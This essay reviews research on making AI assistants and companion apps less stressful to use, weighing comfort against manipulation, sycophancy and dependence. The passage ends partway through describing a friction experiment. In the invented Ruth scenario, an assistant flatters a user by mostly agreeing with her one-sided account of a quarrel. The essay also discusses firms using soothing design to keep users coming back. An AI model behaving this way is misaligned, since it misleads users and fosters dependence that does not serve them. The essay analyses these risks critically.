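# Making AI Systems Less Stressful to Use: Comfort, Manipulation and Dependence

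## What makes an AI system stressful or comfortable to use

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them to write, look things up, plan and talk about their own lives. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai are mainly for social or emotional conversation with an artificial character. Designers of both decide how long the answers are, how friendly they sound, how much the software stores about the user and whether it offers things the user didn't ask for. These decisions affect how stressful a conversation is for the user. They can also affect what the user believes, how often the user comes back and how much money the company makes, so people disagree about whether a gentler assistant is better.

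"Interaction stress" is a working term for the effort, frustration, uncertainty and fear of being judged that a person feels when using a system. It is not a diagnosis or an established scale, and its four parts can change independently. Comfort design is any design choice meant to lower interaction stress. Friction is effort, delay or discomfort in an interaction, whether accidental or deliberate. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, distinguishes productive friction, where the user and model work through a difficulty and make progress, from unproductive friction, which brings only confusion, wasted effort or delay.

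### Four sources of stress

Cognitive load theory, a branch of psychology, distinguishes the mental effort that comes from a task's own complexity (intrinsic load) from the effort added by poor presentation (extraneous load). In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated both from the chat transcripts of 34 finance professionals who carried out a complex valuation with help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Extraneous load was about three times as strongly associated with worse work as intrinsic load was, and the association was stronger among less experienced professionals. The strongest predictor of worse work was the model changing tasks without being asked. These are associations, and the load estimates come from the transcripts, not from what the professionals said they felt. Still, they suggest that designers might save people effort with fluent, clearly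 ordered answers, fewer interruptions, and memory that spares users from explaining the background again.

Users get frustrated when a system fails, for example by misreading a request or getting a fact wrong. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 mostly young people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that the researchers had prompted to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Competence lowered frustration by about two points on a seven-point scale, and warmth lowered it by about 0.7. Making a system work well therefore reduces frustration more than making it sound warm, though designers can add warmth even when the system works badly. Warmth also raised ratings of usefulness by half a point or slightly more at every level of competence, so a friendly tone can make a system seem more useful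 without making it more capable.

Users may be uncertain whether an answer will be right, whether a notification will arrive at a bad moment, or where their words will end up. Unfamiliarity alone may matter less than expected. In *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions*, Datar, Ferland and colleagues expected students with little or no experience of smart home systems to find a voice assistant mildly stressful. Among the ten students with a resting measurement, heart rate rose by about four beats per minute during a speech to an interviewer, but was about one beat below the resting level during the talk with the assistant. The sample was tiny, a person was secretly running the assistant, and the questions were mostly about the students' schedules. Worry about personal information may be harder to eliminate through design. One participant in *The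 Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) felt uncomfortable knowing that a bot could pass the information on.

Designers can reduce uncertainty by making message timing predictable and stating plainly what information the software stores. Constant availability also helps because users know they will get an answer, and memory lets them continue an earlier conversation. Fluent, confident wording also makes users feel less uncertain, though the answer may be no more reliable.

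Fear of being judged matters most when the conversation is personal. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what sharing it with a human listener and with an AI chatbot would be like. The 1,894 people in the analysis rated humans as clearly more judgemental but also more supportive, and saw no real difference in the quality of advice. The perceived gaps in support and judgement were the two main predictors of which partner a person chose. But those who chose a human rated the two as about equally judgemental, so many people do not feel this stress.

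Confiding in an AI can be a great relief for some people. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, quotes a participant on the autism spectrum who tends to overshare, expects people to judge this, and feels safer telling certain things to an AI. Another participant held back less with an AI than with a therapist and could talk to it for hours, "versus just an hour every other week". The design choices behind this relief are warm wording, constant availability and validation, which means treating the user's feelings as understandable.

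A design choice that lowers one kind of stress can raise another. Memory saves users effort, but *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational user interfaces, cites evidence that people may feel more judged when a chatbot recalls their past words precisely. A participant in the ephemerality study was comfortable because the chatbot would not remember. In *Designing Social Actors*, Alberts (2024) argues that too much friendliness can seem invasive and too much flattery manipulative. Alberts imagines a phone user named Sam who gets cheerful, wheedling messages all morning from a therapy chatbot, a meditation app and a language course.

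### Comfort, warmth, sycophancy, reliance and dependence

Arguments about these products go wrong when people treat five different things as one. Suppose a jobseeker asks an assistant to look over a cover letter.

- Comfort is the user's own state, low interaction stress. The jobseeker gets a clear reply in seconds and feels at ease.
- Warmth is the degree to which a system's wording leads users to infer good intentions, friendliness and care. The reply opens with "Good luck with this one".
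- Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery at the cost of accuracy or good advice. The reply calls the letter excellent although it names the wrong employer.
- Reliance is regular use of a system for something the user needs, with no judgement implied. The jobseeker has the assistant proofread every application.
- Dependence is reliance that persists or grows though it no longer serves the user, or that the user cannot give up without harm. The jobseeker now has the job, writes perfectly well, and cannot bring herself to send a two-line email unchecked.

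A reply can be warm without being sycophantic ("Good luck with this one, but you've named the wrong company"), and even a curt reply can flatter. Comfort also isn't evidence of harmful dependence, since people rely comfortably on glasses.

Three more terms describe what a system or a company does to the user. Relationship-seeking is when a system acts as if it wants a bond with the user, for instance by claiming to have missed them. Manipulation is influence that works by staying hidden, bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting a weakness, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts. Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good, as when an app locks itself at midnight. The clearest evidence on how these behaviours affect people comes from randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference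 in outcome to the condition.

### Early research

People found comfort in talking to a machine long before today's models. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own sentences. It looked for a keyword, matched the sentence to a template and filled in a stock reply, so that "It seems that you hate me" might come back as "What makes you think I hate you". A therapist was a convenient model because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. Users credited the program with knowledge and insight, which preserved their "sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum admitted that ELIZA had so far depended on hiding how little it understood, and he was wary of how easily it kept up that illusion: "A certain danger lurks there." His secretary, who had watched him build the program,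 typed a few sentences into it and asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, follows this episode through his writings. By 1976 he was warning that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's request also allows a milder reading, that she knew ELIZA was a machine and wanted privacy from Weizenbaum.

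Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested whether a computer could relieve frustration by responding to it with sympathy. They gave 70 people a simple adventure game and, for half of them, made the character freeze while the clock ran on. An on-screen questionnaire then either ignored the players' feelings, let them vent, or answered their reported frustration with sympathy ("That must feel lousy") and an apology. Everyone played again without delays and could quit after three minutes. Players who had received sympathy kept playing significantly longer, while those who had vented played no longer than those whose feelings were ignored. Klein and colleagues concluded that sympathy had relieved the players' frustration. The evidence for this is weak, because sympathy also lengthened play among people who had met no delays, and the thesis behind the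 paper, Klein's *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1999), found little of statistical significance in players' reports of how they felt. The experiment measured willingness to keep using a deliberately boring product, which a seller would also want to increase. Klein recognised this problem and warned of "computational Prozac" that calms customers who ought to be demanding their money back.

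### A quarrel and an assistant

In an invented example, Ruth, an adult who dreads confrontation, pulled out of a holiday with an old friend at the last minute. The friend lost a deposit and said some harsh things, Ruth said some back, and they have not spoken since. Every night Ruth opens a general assistant, not a companion app, and goes over the quarrel. Like Ruth, many people use AI for emotional support. Shi and colleagues put the share who report doing so at around 25%. The assistant's replies soothe Ruth. They mostly agree with her, partly because training that rewards the answers people like tends to produce agreeable models. The assistant keeps notes from earlier nights and drafts messages to the friend, but Ruth has sent none of them.

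Klein had people rather like Ruth in mind. The thesis suggests that shy customers might prefer to complain to a machine, because it spares them a confrontation, and recommends offering this alongside human staff and not in place of them. Each feature that helps Ruth could also hurt her:

| Feature | Stress it relieves | Harm it might cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing, warm wording | Frustration at the deadlock, and fear of a cold response | Her discomfort fades before it has pushed her to call |
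| Agreement | Fear of being judged | She grows surer of a story that starts with the friend's harsh words and leaves out the deposit |
| Memory | The effort of explaining it all again | Each night builds on the last one-sided account, and the product becomes harder to leave |
| Drafted messages | The effort of finding words, and uncertainty about how they will sound | She gets no practice, and the friend reads sentences that are not Ruth's |
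| Availability at any hour | Uncertainty about whether anyone will answer | The assistant takes the place of the friend, or of other people she might have asked |

How Ruth feels at the end of an evening will not tell anyone which column she is in. If she sends a draft in the first week and the two of them meet, the assistant has probably done her a good turn. If she is still polishing drafts three months later, it probably hasn't, and she may have gone to bed equally calm in both cases. Five views compete over how to judge a design like this one:

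- Easier interaction is a benefit, because stress that serves no purpose is simply a cost, and Ruth might otherwise have faced the quarrel with no help at all.
- Some effort and discomfort are worth keeping, because people learn to handle a quarrel, and to see their own part in it, by going through something unpleasant.
- Comfort gives companies a means of manipulation, since a firm that profits when Ruth comes back has a reason to soothe her whether or not it does her good.
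- Adult users should decide for themselves, and a company or government that rations Ruth's comfort for her own good is treating her like a child.
- The relationship as a whole is what counts, so the thing to judge is what months of use do to Ruth's life, her friendships included, and not any single feature or evening.

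## The case that easier interaction is a benefit

Ruth usually feels awful when she opens her assistant and better when she closes it, and at one in the morning nobody else is awake to talk to. People who defend comfort design start from evenings like hers. They make a claim about welfare, that needless stress is bad for people, and a claim about access, that stress keeps people away from help. The argument runs as follows:

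1. Interaction stress is bad for the person who feels it, so anyone who causes it needs a reason.
2. It also stops some people from asking for help or information that they need.
3. Both costs fall hardest on people who are anxious, disabled, stigmatised or isolated, and these people often have the fewest alternatives.
4. Designers can remove much of this stress without taking away anything the person needs.
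5. So designers should generally make systems easier to use, and anyone who wants to keep a source of stress should explain what it is for.

Premise 1 is only that stress isn't good in itself. Stress can still be useful, as when nerves make a student revise. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, because someone has to decide which stress a person can do without. Ruth can certainly do without a confusing menu, but it is harder to say whether she can do without her discomfort about the quarrel. That discomfort might be the only thing that would make her ring her friend, or it might be what stops her.

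Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims with some support. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, cites work linking a lack of empathy in health care with patients avoiding care. In *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, the psychologists Inzlicht and Cameron argue that AI may be especially comforting for people who can't easily get support in person, such as those who are disabled, housebound or living in rural areas. Human help is also scarce and limited to office hours. WBHM's *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* gives an estimate of one mental health clinician for every 340 people in the United States. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani, a psychologist who also works for the chatbot company Kai.ai, contrasts weekly therapy sessions with panic attacks that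 "happen at midnight".

A shortage of clinicians is a separate problem from interaction stress, though, and it would be a reason to offer any cheap help that works, even if it is unpleasant to use. Comfort matters to the access argument only if people refuse or abandon help because it is unpleasant.

### Empathy from the receiving end

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI could improve human lives if it leaves more people feeling heard and cared for. They set aside whether software can feel empathy and focus on how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. People benefit from feeling that someone is concerned about them and understands them, and a language model can produce words that give them this feeling. Some people benefit even when they believe the empathy is simulated, much as viewers get caught up in the life of a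 television character.

Inzlicht and colleagues also point out that human empathy is unreliable. People avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of empathising, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend the rules for someone they feel sorry for. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments, they saw none of these failings. Their testing was informal and used a model that is now years out of date, so it illustrates the argument more than it proves it. The point about tiredness is still easy to believe, because a friend who has heard about Ruth's cancelled holiday five times will probably show that they are tired of it.

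Outside judges tend to find AI good at sounding caring. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites 15 studies that compared AI replies with those of health practitioners, and in 13 of them raters who didn't know the source found the AI more empathic. In the four experiments of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), raters also preferred the AI's replies. But Inzlicht and colleagues thought the people who receive the empathy mattered more than onlookers. In the experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), recipients rated caring responses from AI as more empathic than human ones and said the AI responses made them feel more heard. Yet when they could choose, most wanted a human. In two of the studies, at most about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the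 time. Recipients also noticed how much effort had gone into a response, and this affected how they felt. These results support making AI comfort available to people who want it, but give little support to replacing human listeners with it.

*In praise of empathic AI* is less enthusiastic than its title. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to hide from users that the empathy comes from a machine. They worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find their friends' sympathy disappointing, which could make loneliness worse, and that people who let AI do their caring for them will become less able to care. Sympathy might incline users to put a company's interests before their own. Unconditional sympathy might also encourage bad behaviour, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) later described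 the paper as a defence against misguided criticisms more than as cheerleading for AI. *In praise of empathic AI* makes a good case for premise 1 and acknowledges several ways premise 4 could fail. Ruth's assistant, which mostly agrees with her about a quarrel she helped to cause, may be an example of unconditional sympathy encouraging bad behaviour.

### Confiding without fear of judgement

The access claim is most plausible when the obstacle is embarrassment. Inzlicht and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lucas and colleagues, *It's Only a Computer*, as evidence that people are often more willing to share personal things with a virtual agent than with a person, because they worry less about being judged. They also cite a 2018 study by Ho and colleagues in which people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in a human.

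*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines why Reddit users turn to language models when they are upset. The attractions included constant availability, anonymity, the absence of judgement and not burdening anybody. The last has little to do with shame. Someone may trust a sister completely and still not want to ring her for the third time in a week. Some people also rehearsed difficult conversations with the model, which can be a good use of it. Huang and colleagues warn that people who post on Reddit may not be typical of AI users.

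Confiding can be a relief in itself, and it can also give the facts to someone who can act on them. A machine that makes people more candid provides the relief straight away. If a man tells a chatbot about a lump he has been too embarrassed to mention to anyone, he still needs an examination, so whether the chatbot helps him get care depends on what it tells him to do next.

### Bad news from a doctor or a supposed AI

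Few experiments have directly measured whether talking to a machine is less stressful than talking to a person. Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, with 163 healthy volunteers who role-played patients. In the first interview, the volunteers were told they had a one-in-three chance of having Huntington's disease, a severe inherited brain disorder. After a short break, they were told that a genetic test was positive. They knew no real test had taken place.

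The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive the news from a human doctor in the room, a human doctor on a video call, a text chatbot or a talking avatar. They told the chatbot and avatar groups that they were dealing with an autonomous AI physician, but a person was secretly operating it by choosing lines from a script, a method known as a Wizard of Oz design. All four groups received the same information.

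| Who gave the news | Rated stress | Free recall | Multiple-choice memory | Visual memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor in person | 63.3 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Doctor by video | 63.7 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Supposed AI, text chatbot | 51.1 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Supposed AI, avatar | 53.0 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Mayer and colleagues expected the supposed AI to be more stressful but found the opposite. Stress ratings averaged about 52 across the two AI conditions and 63.5 across the two human ones, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = -0.46). No single pair of conditions differed significantly, so the finding depends on combining them.

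The researchers also measured cortisol, a hormone connected with stress, in five saliva samples. It fell over the session in every group, and average levels did not differ between groups. It fell slightly faster with the avatar than with the doctor in person, but this difference was barely significant and disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, smoking and caffeine. The faster fall in the two AI groups combined remained after the same adjustment. The hormone evidence is therefore weak, but it points in the same direction as the ratings.

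Chatbot users scored significantly lower on multiple-choice memory questions and visual memory than people who had the video doctor or the avatar, but not significantly lower than people who met the doctor in person. Free recall did not differ between any of the groups.

Supporters of comfort design can read this as demonstrating both premises 1 and 4, since people got the same bad news with less distress. Opponents can answer that patients need to remember what such a diagnosis means, and the chatbot's users remembered less of it. They can add that these users may have been calmer because they didn't take the news seriously. Volunteers who found the consultation more credible were also more stressed, and the AI conditions scored somewhat lower on credibility, though not significantly.

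The avatar's users were about as calm as the chatbot's, yet they remembered as much as people who met the doctor in person. This weakens the opponents' case, because it shows that low stress alone doesn't explain the forgetting. Reading the news as text may have had more to do with it. The results are also hard for supporters to use, because the experiment can't separate stress about the disease from stress about having a stranger watch you hear about it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that discomfort at being observed may account for some of the difference. The 11-point difference could mean that the AI removed only this discomfort, which nobody needed, or that it made the disease seem less real and so removed stress a patient might need in order to plan.

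It is also unclear how well the result applies to real patients. The volunteers were mostly young women, and on average they rated the consultation's credibility below the midpoint of the scale. They took part in 2022, when few people had used a capable chatbot.

### Trials of chatbots built to help

Much more research has tested chatbots designed to reduce the stress in people's lives. Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction*, reviewed 34 controlled studies from 2015 to 2025, 29 of them randomised. In about half, stress fell significantly more among chatbot users than in the comparison group, usually by a small to moderate amount. The others found no significant difference, and no study found that a chatbot made stress worse. The studies were too different to combine, so the review gives no average effect, although its full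 title describes it as a meta-analysis.

Counting significant results is a crude way to judge a treatment. The typical trial had around 100 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and researchers may have left some disappointing trials unpublished. Only 17% of the studies had stress as a main outcome, and only four of the chatbots used large language models. University students and people from the general community seemed to benefit more than clinical groups did. This is a problem for premise 3 because the people who most need help may benefit less from chatbots.

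These programs also address a different kind of stress from the one in premise 1. Most teach coping skills such as mindfulness or techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A chatbot can teach these skills and still be a chore to use. In *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters*, Schillings, Meißner and colleagues (2024) gave half of 118 stressed adults a three-week course from a chatbot that followed fixed rules. Users became more mindful and better at reinterpreting situations, but they were no less stressed than the control group. The course took 20 to 40 minutes a day, and people finished 58% of it on average. Those who skipped parts mostly said they had no time.

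The best recent trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai shares many features with Ruth's assistant. According to Shoshani's interview with HCPLive, it works inside ordinary messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations, checks in during difficult periods and offers exercises as short as two minutes.

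By the end, anxiety had fallen about two points further on a 0-to-21 scale with Kai than with either alternative. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 58% of Kai's users no longer had them, against 14% in group therapy and 10% on the waiting list. Depression also fell more with Kai than on the waiting list, but not more than in group therapy after adjustment, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the advantages in anxiety and well-being remained three months later, although about 35% of each group had dropped out by then.

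This is good evidence that a comfortable, always-available chatbot can help distressed students, but weaker evidence that a chatbot is better than therapy. Kai beat group therapy on anxiety by 2.17 points and the waiting list by 2.15, so the group therapy in this trial apparently helped anxiety no more than waiting did. The students rated their own symptoms, and Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai also has a human support team, available around the clock, that the system alerts when a user seems to be at risk.

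Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, also did well in a trial with 210 adults. After four weeks, users' depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% and their anxiety by 31%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The control group had no access to the chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effects of the chatbot's therapy from those of getting attention or expecting to improve.

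Pooled results are more modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The review found a small reduction in depression (g = -0.21), which was not distinguishable from zero under a stricter calculation, and no significant reduction in anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. The results also depend on what the chatbots are compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) pooled trials with university students and found that chatbots reduced anxiety and depression by around 0.4 standard deviations each compared with little or no help. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable advantage.

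The trial in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ease of use itself. The researchers gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression the same six-week CBT course, either through an app with a sympathetic chatbot or as a static digital workbook. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups. Users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions seemed to improve more, but they may have been more motivated.

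Limbic, the company behind the app, ran this trial, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. The results are a reason not to assume that extra use brings extra benefit. They don't refute the access argument, because everyone in the trial had volunteered for a study that paid them. The trial probably didn't include people who would never open a workbook but might talk to a chatbot.

### Relief that may not last

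Critics object that relief is not evidence of lasting benefit. One reader of Inzlicht and Cameron's essay compared research on AI empathy to judging potato chips by how happy people are while eating them. Some benefits do fade quickly. Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues describe a program called Stressbot that reduced stress modestly after three weeks, but the difference was gone a month later. They also cite an analysis of 18 trials in which chatbots' effects on anxiety and depression had faded by three months.

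Defenders can reply that relief is worth having while it lasts. Nobody withholds a painkiller from someone with a migraine because it won't prevent the next one. If Ruth sleeps instead of lying awake, she benefits from that night's sleep. This is a good answer as long as the relief does no harm later, and only longer trials of everyday and companion use can establish whether it does.

They can also ask what the person would have had instead. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, says that nothing replaces in-person care but that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". Inzlicht and Cameron complain that critics compare AI with an idealised human listener, when real friends and therapists are sometimes tired, distracted and only going through the motions. This reply is convincing for a housebound person at the end of a long waiting list, but less so for Ruth, who has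 a friend she could ring.

Some benefits seem to last for a while. Kai's advantage was still there after three months, and Zijtregtop's *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* reports evidence from Mexico that a phone app can produce lasting improvements in well-being.

Shoshani gives a more ambitious reply in the HCPLive interview, calling Kai a "transitional bridge" that can steady people enough for them to reconnect with friends, family and clinicians. If that is right, even brief relief could lead to lasting benefits. But the main outcomes of the Kai trial were symptoms, well-being and life satisfaction. To test Shoshani's claim, researchers would need to count how many users went on to book an appointment or call a friend.

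## The case for keeping some effort and discomfort

A person who already feels better has less reason to ring a friend, so it may turn out that few Kai users did so. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Against frictionless AI*. They accept that AI makes intellectual work easier and relieves loneliness, but both benefits concern them. Friction, in their sense, often brings both frustration and corrective feedback, and they argue that some friction helps people learn, pushes them towards each other and gives their work meaning.

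### Learning, loneliness and labour

The argument about learning has the most evidence. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for challenges that make people perform worse while studying but remember more later. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* lists several: spreading practice out over time, mixing different kinds of problem, producing an answer before seeing it, and recalling material from memory. A student who tests herself a week after a lecture makes plenty of mistakes and probably feels less prepared than one who rereads the notes, but she is likely to remember more in the exam. When a student asks ChatGPT to summarise a chapter, the model does the selecting and rephrasing that would have helped the student remember it.

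Field studies of students mostly fit this account. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites several in which AI help improved students' homework but worsened their results in closed-book exams. It also cites an exception, in which people who practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples put in less effort but later wrote better letters without help. So effort seems to help when it makes people do the thinking they will need to do again, though a good example can sometimes substitute for that effort.

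The argument about loneliness has less support. Zohar and colleagues describe loneliness as a biological signal, like hunger or pain, that something needs attention. It gets people to contact a friend they haven't seen for months or accept an invitation they would normally turn down, and it makes them more willing to have difficult conversations. An AI companion soothes the feeling, so the person may never do any of these things. Friends also help people see their own mistakes by disagreeing with them, which an AI companion rarely does. On this view, Ruth's unease about the quarrel is also a signal, and the assistant weakens it.

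The comparison with pain also supports the case for reducing discomfort. People take painkillers and still go to the dentist, and someone in less pain may find it easier to go. Discomfort is also useful as a signal only to someone who can act on it. Zohar and colleagues cite no experiment in which people who got comfort from an AI then made less effort with other people.

Effort matters because people value what they have worked for. In research that Zohar and colleagues describe, adding friction to a pointless task made it feel more purposeful, and people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose written with AI. Moderate effort adds meaning, but too much overwhelms people. Zohar and colleagues fear a vicious circle in which people's own work looks poor compared with the AI's, so they try less and come to need the AI more. The pricing result shows only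 that people get attached to their own work, which isn't always good for them. Still, an apology that someone struggled to write might mean more to them than a better one they didn't write.

Bloom and Inzlicht also co-wrote the earlier paper in praise of empathic AI, and their new essay is mostly consistent with it. Inzlicht and colleagues had already warned that tireless sympathy could make human friends seem disappointing, and Zohar and colleagues still think it would be cruel to deny AI companions to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves "cautious optimists". But the two papers differ on relief. The earlier one treats comfort as the benefit and the harms as side effects that better design might avoid, while the later one treats relief itself as a possible harm because it removes a useful feeling. Making the assistant more honest or less flattering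 would not fully answer that objection.

### Social skill and practice

A related argument comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on good character. Aristotle held that people become patient or brave by repeatedly acting that way, much as they learn to play an instrument. If that is right, they can also lose these traits through lack of practice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Can Help Us Live More Deliberately* applies this idea to AI, arguing that people become reflective and ethical by constantly adjusting to the world around them, and that frictionless communication may let their "ethical virtues atrophy from disuse".

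Critics call the loss of such abilities social deskilling. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* explains how it might happen. Asking someone for sympathy is often an imposition, and they may respond with unwelcome advice. An AI that is always ready with compassion is easier to ask, so people will stop asking each other for sympathy and stop giving it. When Ruth takes the quarrel to her assistant for the tenth time, she spares her other friends a dull evening, but they get no practice at listening to her.

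The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports a similar warning from researchers that always-agreeable support could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships. Someone who talks to an AI but sees as many people as before gets no less practice. Some people may even get more, like the Reddit users who rehearsed difficult conversations with a chatbot. Social deskilling is still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well people handle a hard conversation before and after months of use.

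### Telling useful friction from useless friction

Zohar and colleagues defend effort without objecting to washing machines or power steering, which they say remove excess friction, the tedious or insurmountable obstacles that do little for learning or meaning. They argue that AI also removes beneficial friction, because it takes over intellectual and creative work and can take over nearly all of it. *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, an opinion paper by Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction. It argues that cluttered screens and slow responses use up attention without helping anybody think, while a structured disagreement between AI systems makes users weigh the arguments.

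The distinction is clear at the extremes but doesn't help designers much in between. Excess friction is defined as friction with little benefit, and nobody knows how much benefit a difficulty will bring until someone has gone through it.

The same difficulty can help one person and obstruct another. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas, then disrupted its output by hiding every second word, slowing the text down or replacing the idea with a cryptic metaphor. One designer found the metaphors liberating. Another, who had pasted in the AI's ideas unchanged when the tool worked normally, found all the interference annoying. A sample of six is too small to show how common each reaction is, and everyone met the conditions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the complaints. But the study raises the possibility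 that the people who rely on AI most are the least willing to accept added difficulty.

It isn't obvious who should decide which friction to keep. Users know their own goals, but they can misjudge what helps them. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Professor Gosline, who studies how people work with AI, says people often fail to notice when friction improves their performance. A company can see how millions of people use its product, but it has a commercial reason to remove anything that makes them leave. Teachers are better placed than either because a course has agreed aims and an exam, but Ruth isn't taking a course. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend that designers explain what the friction is for and let users escape it. That seems the right default for adults, although an easy escape may defeat the purpose for those who most need the friction.

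The argument also has to account for people who already find ordinary interaction hard. If the benefits of effort rise and then fall as effort increases, someone who finds every conversation exhausting may be well past the peak, and making things easier would help. The participant on the autism spectrum who felt safer confiding in an AI had probably already faced plenty of friction. Zohar and colleagues make an exception for people isolated by circumstances, including those whose disability confines them to the house. They also think older people lose less from AI than young people do, because older people have already learned to persevere.

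But age is only a rough guide. Zohar and colleagues worry about adolescents who are still learning to form friendships and romantic relationships. A very anxious adolescent needs that practice but may find it overwhelming. The essay gives no way to tell whether such a person needs more exposure to other people or a gentler start.

### Experiments that add friction on purpose

The idea of adding friction to AI systems comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these "cognitive forcing functions" to decisions people make with AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In three versions of the interface,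 users had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

People who used these versions relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still relied on them too much. People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that people who don't enjoy it are the most drawn to effortless AI, so giving everyone the same friction could do the least for the people who need it most.

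Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried a more helpful kind of friction with 297 American knowledge workers, who each wrote two business briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half had a metacognitive scaffold, a set of prompts to get people to plan and monitor their own thinking. After their opening request to the AI, these workers were asked what the brief should convey, who would read it and what the reader should do, and were then helped to break the task into parts. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

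The scaffold improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, and its users were still 0.07 points ahead on the second. These differences are small, and an AI model scored the briefs. Human raters who marked 107 of them found a larger advantage, about 0.44 points on both the first and second briefs. Three days later, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though naming a topic is an easy test and only about half of the participants answered the survey. But people using the scaffold spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16, found it more taxing, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful. The extra workload largely disappeared when the scaffold was removed.

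On the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants (40%) copied much of the task's wording into their prompts, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus. This included 37% of those who had used the scaffold and 44% of the rest. People who had used the scaffold wrote clearer prompts on average, but many participants still chose the easier option once they could.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, at Google DeepMind, made the friction depend on what the user had done. Their 398 participants wrote a short essay about the four-day working week under one of four conditions:

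- An ordinary chatbot would write text from the start.
- An "engage-to-unlock" assistant at first only coached, and would write text once the draft contained a position and a supporting argument.
- A "time-matched" assistant also began as a coach, but its writing feature unlocked after a delay copied from someone in the engage-to-unlock group, whatever the user had written.
- A final group had no AI.

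Everyone then judged, without AI, whether eight passages about the same sources were sound.

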